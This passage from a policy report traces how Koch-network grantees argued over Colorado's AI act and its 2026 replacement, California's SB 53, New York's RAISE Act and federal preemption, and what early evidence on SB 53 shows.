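The Independence Institute counts as an ally. Grantable's *Independence Institute*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists no Koch network body among its five largest funders from 2020 to 2024. The National Philanthropic Trust, one of the five, is an intermediary that Stand Together Trust funded in 2024, but this does not show that the institute received Koch money.

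The signatories asked the legislature to delay the act until August 2027 and narrow it in the meantime. They repeated the usual objections to compliance costs and unclear terms, but also endorsed protecting people from discriminatory decisions and praised the state task force's "practical recommendations". R Street wrote in its own commentary that month that the task force had "offered no concrete solutions".

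Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's main sponsor, proposed a replacement, but the legislature instead delayed the act by five months, until 30 June 2026. The coalition had asked for an 18-month delay. Weiser and Polis had supported a delay since the spring, so the letter could have had only a modest effect on the decision.

### The lawsuit and the 2026 replacement

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the act on constitutional grounds, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintended disparities and by exempting some measures to promote diversity. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department had jointly asked for the suspension because the legislature might soon change the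 law (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). The judge did not rule on whether the act was constitutional.

Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

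| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | A substantial factor in a consequential decision | Materially influence a consequential decision |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes, for developers and deployers | No |
| Impact assessment and yearly review | Yes, for deployers | No |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
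| Human review | If technically feasible | A right to request "meaningful" review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days' notice until 2030 |

In the hiring example, the vendor must still document its system for the employer, and a rejected applicant can still correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. But neither company has to look for a pattern of discrimination in advance. This is close to what R Street had wanted. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the act also has no exemption for small organisations, so some small employers may have duties that the 2024 act would have spared them.

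The grantees' arguments fared well, but other people did most of the work of replacing the act. Polis had chosen a working group of lawmakers, business leaders, consumer advocates and lawyers, and the group's proposal became the basis of the bill. At a Senate hearing on 5 May, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill, while the state Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports asked for amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) again lists no grantee among the speakers.

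Rodriguez told the same hearing that his original law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent to influence AI policy, News From The States reported. He had an obvious interest in blaming the companies for the failure of his act, which even the attorney general thought badly drafted. But the lawsuit and the local business lobby put far more direct pressure on the legislature than the think tanks' commentaries did.

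### The law in December 2026

The 2024 act is no longer law, and the duties in its replacement begin on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's pending case might delay the duties, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

Weiser's department published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The Chamber also wanted a narrower reading of "material influence", so the dispute over which systems the law covers has continued beyond the 2024 act. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center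 (EPIC), urged stronger rules.

The department has said only that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objected that this does not bind future enforcement decisions. Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the November election for attorney general and will soon make those decisions (Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*).

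## 2025 and 2026: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the case for federal preemption

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow their advice. Newsom signed it that September. Koch network grantees played little visible part in the debate over SB 53. They put more effort into opposing New York's RAISE Act and into asking Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws.

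### What SB 53 kept and dropped

*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the independent audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

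Instead, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a developer with a weak framework can comply if it describes the framework honestly and follows it.

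These duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. Because the law doesn't measure the cost of training, it avoids the problem with falling computing prices that the June 2024 coalition letter identified in SB 1047.

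The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed out that the revenue test has a different weakness, because a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. As with SB 1047's dollar threshold, lawmakers could not fully satisfy both this complaint and the grantees' warnings about burdens on start-ups.

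Late amendments weakened the bill further. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added yearly independent audits from 2030. By September, amendments had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

The committee's September register lists nine opponents of SB 53, four of which would have accepted the bill with further amendments. All nine are business or trade groups, and no Koch network grantee appears in the July or September register. More than 50 organisations supported the bill, including the AI developer Anthropic, which told the committee that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

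The grantees may have found SB 53 too mild to fight, but they had also turned their attention to Washington. On 18 September, eleven days before Newsom signed the bill, Adam Thierer of R Street testified to a House subcommittee and asked Congress to override all state regulation of frontier models (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He did not discuss SB 53 by name, but the override would have included it.

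### The May 2025 letter against the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act. On 12 May 2025, nine signatories opposed the bill in a coalition letter to the legislature's leaders, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). R Street and TechFreedom, both grantees, signed as organisations. Neil Chilson signed as an individual, with his Abundance Institute position listed for identification only. The other six were business and technology groups, including NetChoice and Chamber of Progress.

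The signers warned that testing and audits would burden "upstart model developers" most, and noted that New York had more than 2,000 AI start-ups. But the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Few if any of those start-ups would have spent close to that much, and the signers did not name any that would.

Their claim about audits was better supported, since the bill then required audits every year. They also suggested that developers might need "affirmative approval" before releasing a model, but the bill had no licensing system. Developers would have judged for themselves whether a release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have sued a developer that judged badly.

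They objected to liability, arguing that nobody can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model, and compared the bill to blaming a car maker for every accident on the road. But the bill covered only critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage), and only where a model had caused or materially enabled it. A developer can test whether its model helps with biological weapons without predicting every other use. Developers would still have had to guess what a court would consider an unreasonable risk, which is a real drawback of such a broad standard.

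The signers also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities, if frontier models were so dangerous. The exemption is inconsistent, since a university's model could do as much harm as a company's. But the legislature could fix that by removing the exemption, so the inconsistency doesn't support the signers' claim that the whole bill was unnecessary.

Their last main complaint was that New York would regulate developers across the country, whatever their ties to the state, and that companies might withhold their best models from New Yorkers. The bill applied to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer could have avoided it only by giving up the New York market. Bores told TechCrunch in June 2025 that companies had no economic reason to leave. That seems right, because New York's market is large and most of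 the bill's duties resembled what the leading developers already said they did.

### How the RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. By then the bill no longer required audits, and its fines were capped at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, instead of being based on a company's computing costs. R Street, TechFreedom and six business groups had objected to the audits and the original fines in their May letter. Any of them may have contributed to the changes, but nothing shows whose objections mattered most.

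Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, took six months to decide. In September she said it was hard for companies when each state had its own rules, and that this was not "a model for inspiring innovation". Thierer quoted her to Congress in arguing for preemption. Hochul instead signed the bill in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 much more closely.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act keeps the shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

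| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on release if risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours |
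| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $1 million |

### The patchwork argument

The case for preemption starts with the number of state bills. In its comments to the White House, *AI Action Plan* (2025), Americans for Prosperity counted more than 800 state proposals by mid-March 2025. It argued that if every state regulates a different aspect of the same technology, the cost of complying with all the rules will stifle competition. It gave Colorado's act and SB 1047 as examples, and said that SB 1047 would have created "a massive bureaucracy". But the version that Newsom vetoed would have created only a board inside an existing agency.

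By September, Thierer put the number of pending bills at more than 1,000. But most bills never become law, and many of those that pass place no duties on AI companies. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) reports that about 250 of the bills introduced in 2025 concerned the government's own use of AI.

The laws on frontier models have also become more alike. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington foreign policy think tank CSIS, concludes that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet both California's and New York's deadlines. It must still file two reports and check two sets of definitions, a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue.

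The argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary employers and lenders as well as AI developers. Thierer warned of dozens of definitions of "high risk" AI and of a "substantial factor" in a decision. A firm that hires in 20 states could have real difficulty if each state defined these terms differently.

### Large states and national policy

Thierer also argued that California and New York would set policy for everyone else. He told the subcommittee that states can't serve as laboratories for different policies if companies everywhere have to follow the strictest one. He was probably right that developers won't train a separate model for each state.

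This is hard to reconcile with the first argument, because if companies all follow the strictest state's law, they face one standard rather than fifty. Both problems can occur together only where the laws require different things, such as different forms or tests, so that complying with one doesn't satisfy the others.

Americans for Prosperity also raised a democratic objection in its letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Voters in Ohio have no say over a California law that affects the AI they use. This is a good reason for Congress to pass its own law, but a much weaker reason to block state laws before it does, because Californians would lose their protections without Ohioans gaining any.

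Thierer added that federal officials have technical expertise and classified intelligence that states lack. This is probably the best argument for the federal government to lead on weapons risks. He wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to oversee frontier safety. SB 53 leaves some room for a federal role, since California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict.

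### The learning period

The grantees' third step addressed the problem that Congress had not agreed on any rules. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, proposed that Congress pause new AI-specific rules for a limited time. In his view, the pause would give small companies and open-source developers room to experiment and let policymakers find out which problems needed regulation. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety would still apply. Americans for Prosperity had asked the White House for a similar moratorium the month before.

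Both pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from placing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Thierer also cited a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

Neither precedent fits frontier models well. The tax moratorium covered taxes, which a state can impose later with little loss. The spaceflight moratorium restricted rules that protect people who chose to fly, but the government could still regulate launches to protect the public. The risks that SB 53 addresses fall mostly on people who never chose to take them. The precedents also suggest that a temporary pause may last, since Congress made the tax moratorium permanent in 2016 and the spaceflight moratorium will not expire until 2028.

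A moratorium might also have limited what policymakers could learn while it lasted. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents and publish their risk assessments. Policymakers would want this kind of evidence during a moratorium, and existing laws don't require developers to disclose it.

Civil rights and consumer groups rejected federal preemption, telling President Trump in a letter that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium" (Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025).

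### Preemption in Congress and the White House

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of preemption, attributed the defeat to drafting flaws and the difficulty of fitting the measure into the Senate's budget rules.

Republican leaders tried again that winter to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, and again gave up. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a $150 million lobbying fight over the states' powers. ARI, one of the main groups opposing the block, defended state laws with money from donors concerned about AI safety, so both it and the Koch network's grantees had funders with a view on the subject.

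Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to the National Law Review, the order used federal funding to pressure states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. The administration could still challenge state laws in court, as it did when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's act.

On 28 January 2026, Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group in the Koch network, sent Congress its letter in favour of temporary preemption, with 43 signatories. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* confirms that the group "spearheaded" the effort. Two other campaign groups in the network, the LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America, also signed, as did Chilson, Thierer and Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute. The signatories asked Congress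 to override "certain" state laws for a limited time, but did not say which laws or for how long.

In March the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the framework thin on details.

Congress then moved towards pairing preemption with federal rules. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would regulate frontier developers and, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), override state laws for three years. LawAI, a legal research organisation, opposed the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

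Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would set national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits. It had thus become harder for the grantees to get federal preemption on their own terms. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them, but the leading federal proposal a year later included the audits that R Street and TechFreedom had opposed in New York.

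None of this had become law by early December 2026. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard with tougher oversight.

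### Disagreements among the grantees

Dean Ball is the clearest example of an SB 1047 critic who accepted some regulation of frontier models. In October 2024, soon after the veto, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about catastrophe, wrote an essay for Time calling for whistleblower protections and for developers to disclose more about their models' capabilities and risks. SB 53 later included versions of both ideas. In August 2025 Ball, by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, praised SB 53's drafters for their restraint and their grasp of the technology.

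Despite his attacks on California, Thierer told the House subcommittee that Congress could consider "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules". Like Ball, he accepted that disclosure might be useful, but he wanted only the federal government to require it.

The grantees also asked for different kinds of preemption. In September 2025, Thierer preferred that Congress expressly override state frontier laws, with no end date. The letter he signed in January asked only for a temporary measure. Nobody from Mercatus, TechFreedom or the Foundation for American Innovation signed that letter, but this is weak evidence that they disagreed, since organisations decline to sign letters for many reasons.

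Illinois has since gone further than California or New York. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In April 2025, Thierer had listed Illinois among the states with bills like SB 1047 and warned that a wave of such laws would be "devastating" to AI innovation. The next month, R Street and TechFreedom opposed yearly audits in New York, one of the provisions they disliked most.

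### Early evidence on SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there are few official figures on how it is working. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first summary of safety incidents by 1 January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due by the same date, as are the Department of Technology's first recommendations on whether to change the law's thresholds.

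An early dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that the company's own framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The accusation shows how outsiders can use a published framework to check a company's conduct, but it does not prove a violation.

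SB 53's costs to developers are probably modest. In a letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic said that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic probably wouldn't have asked for a law that it expected to seriously harm its business, though it did have an interest in rules that also bound its competitors.

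SB 53 is a poor test of critics' prediction that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California. They worried most about start-ups, which SB 53 largely spares, and about audits, shutdown requirements and liability for releasing a dangerous model, which it leaves out. Illinois's audits will be a better test of how stricter rules affect companies, but they do not begin until 2028.
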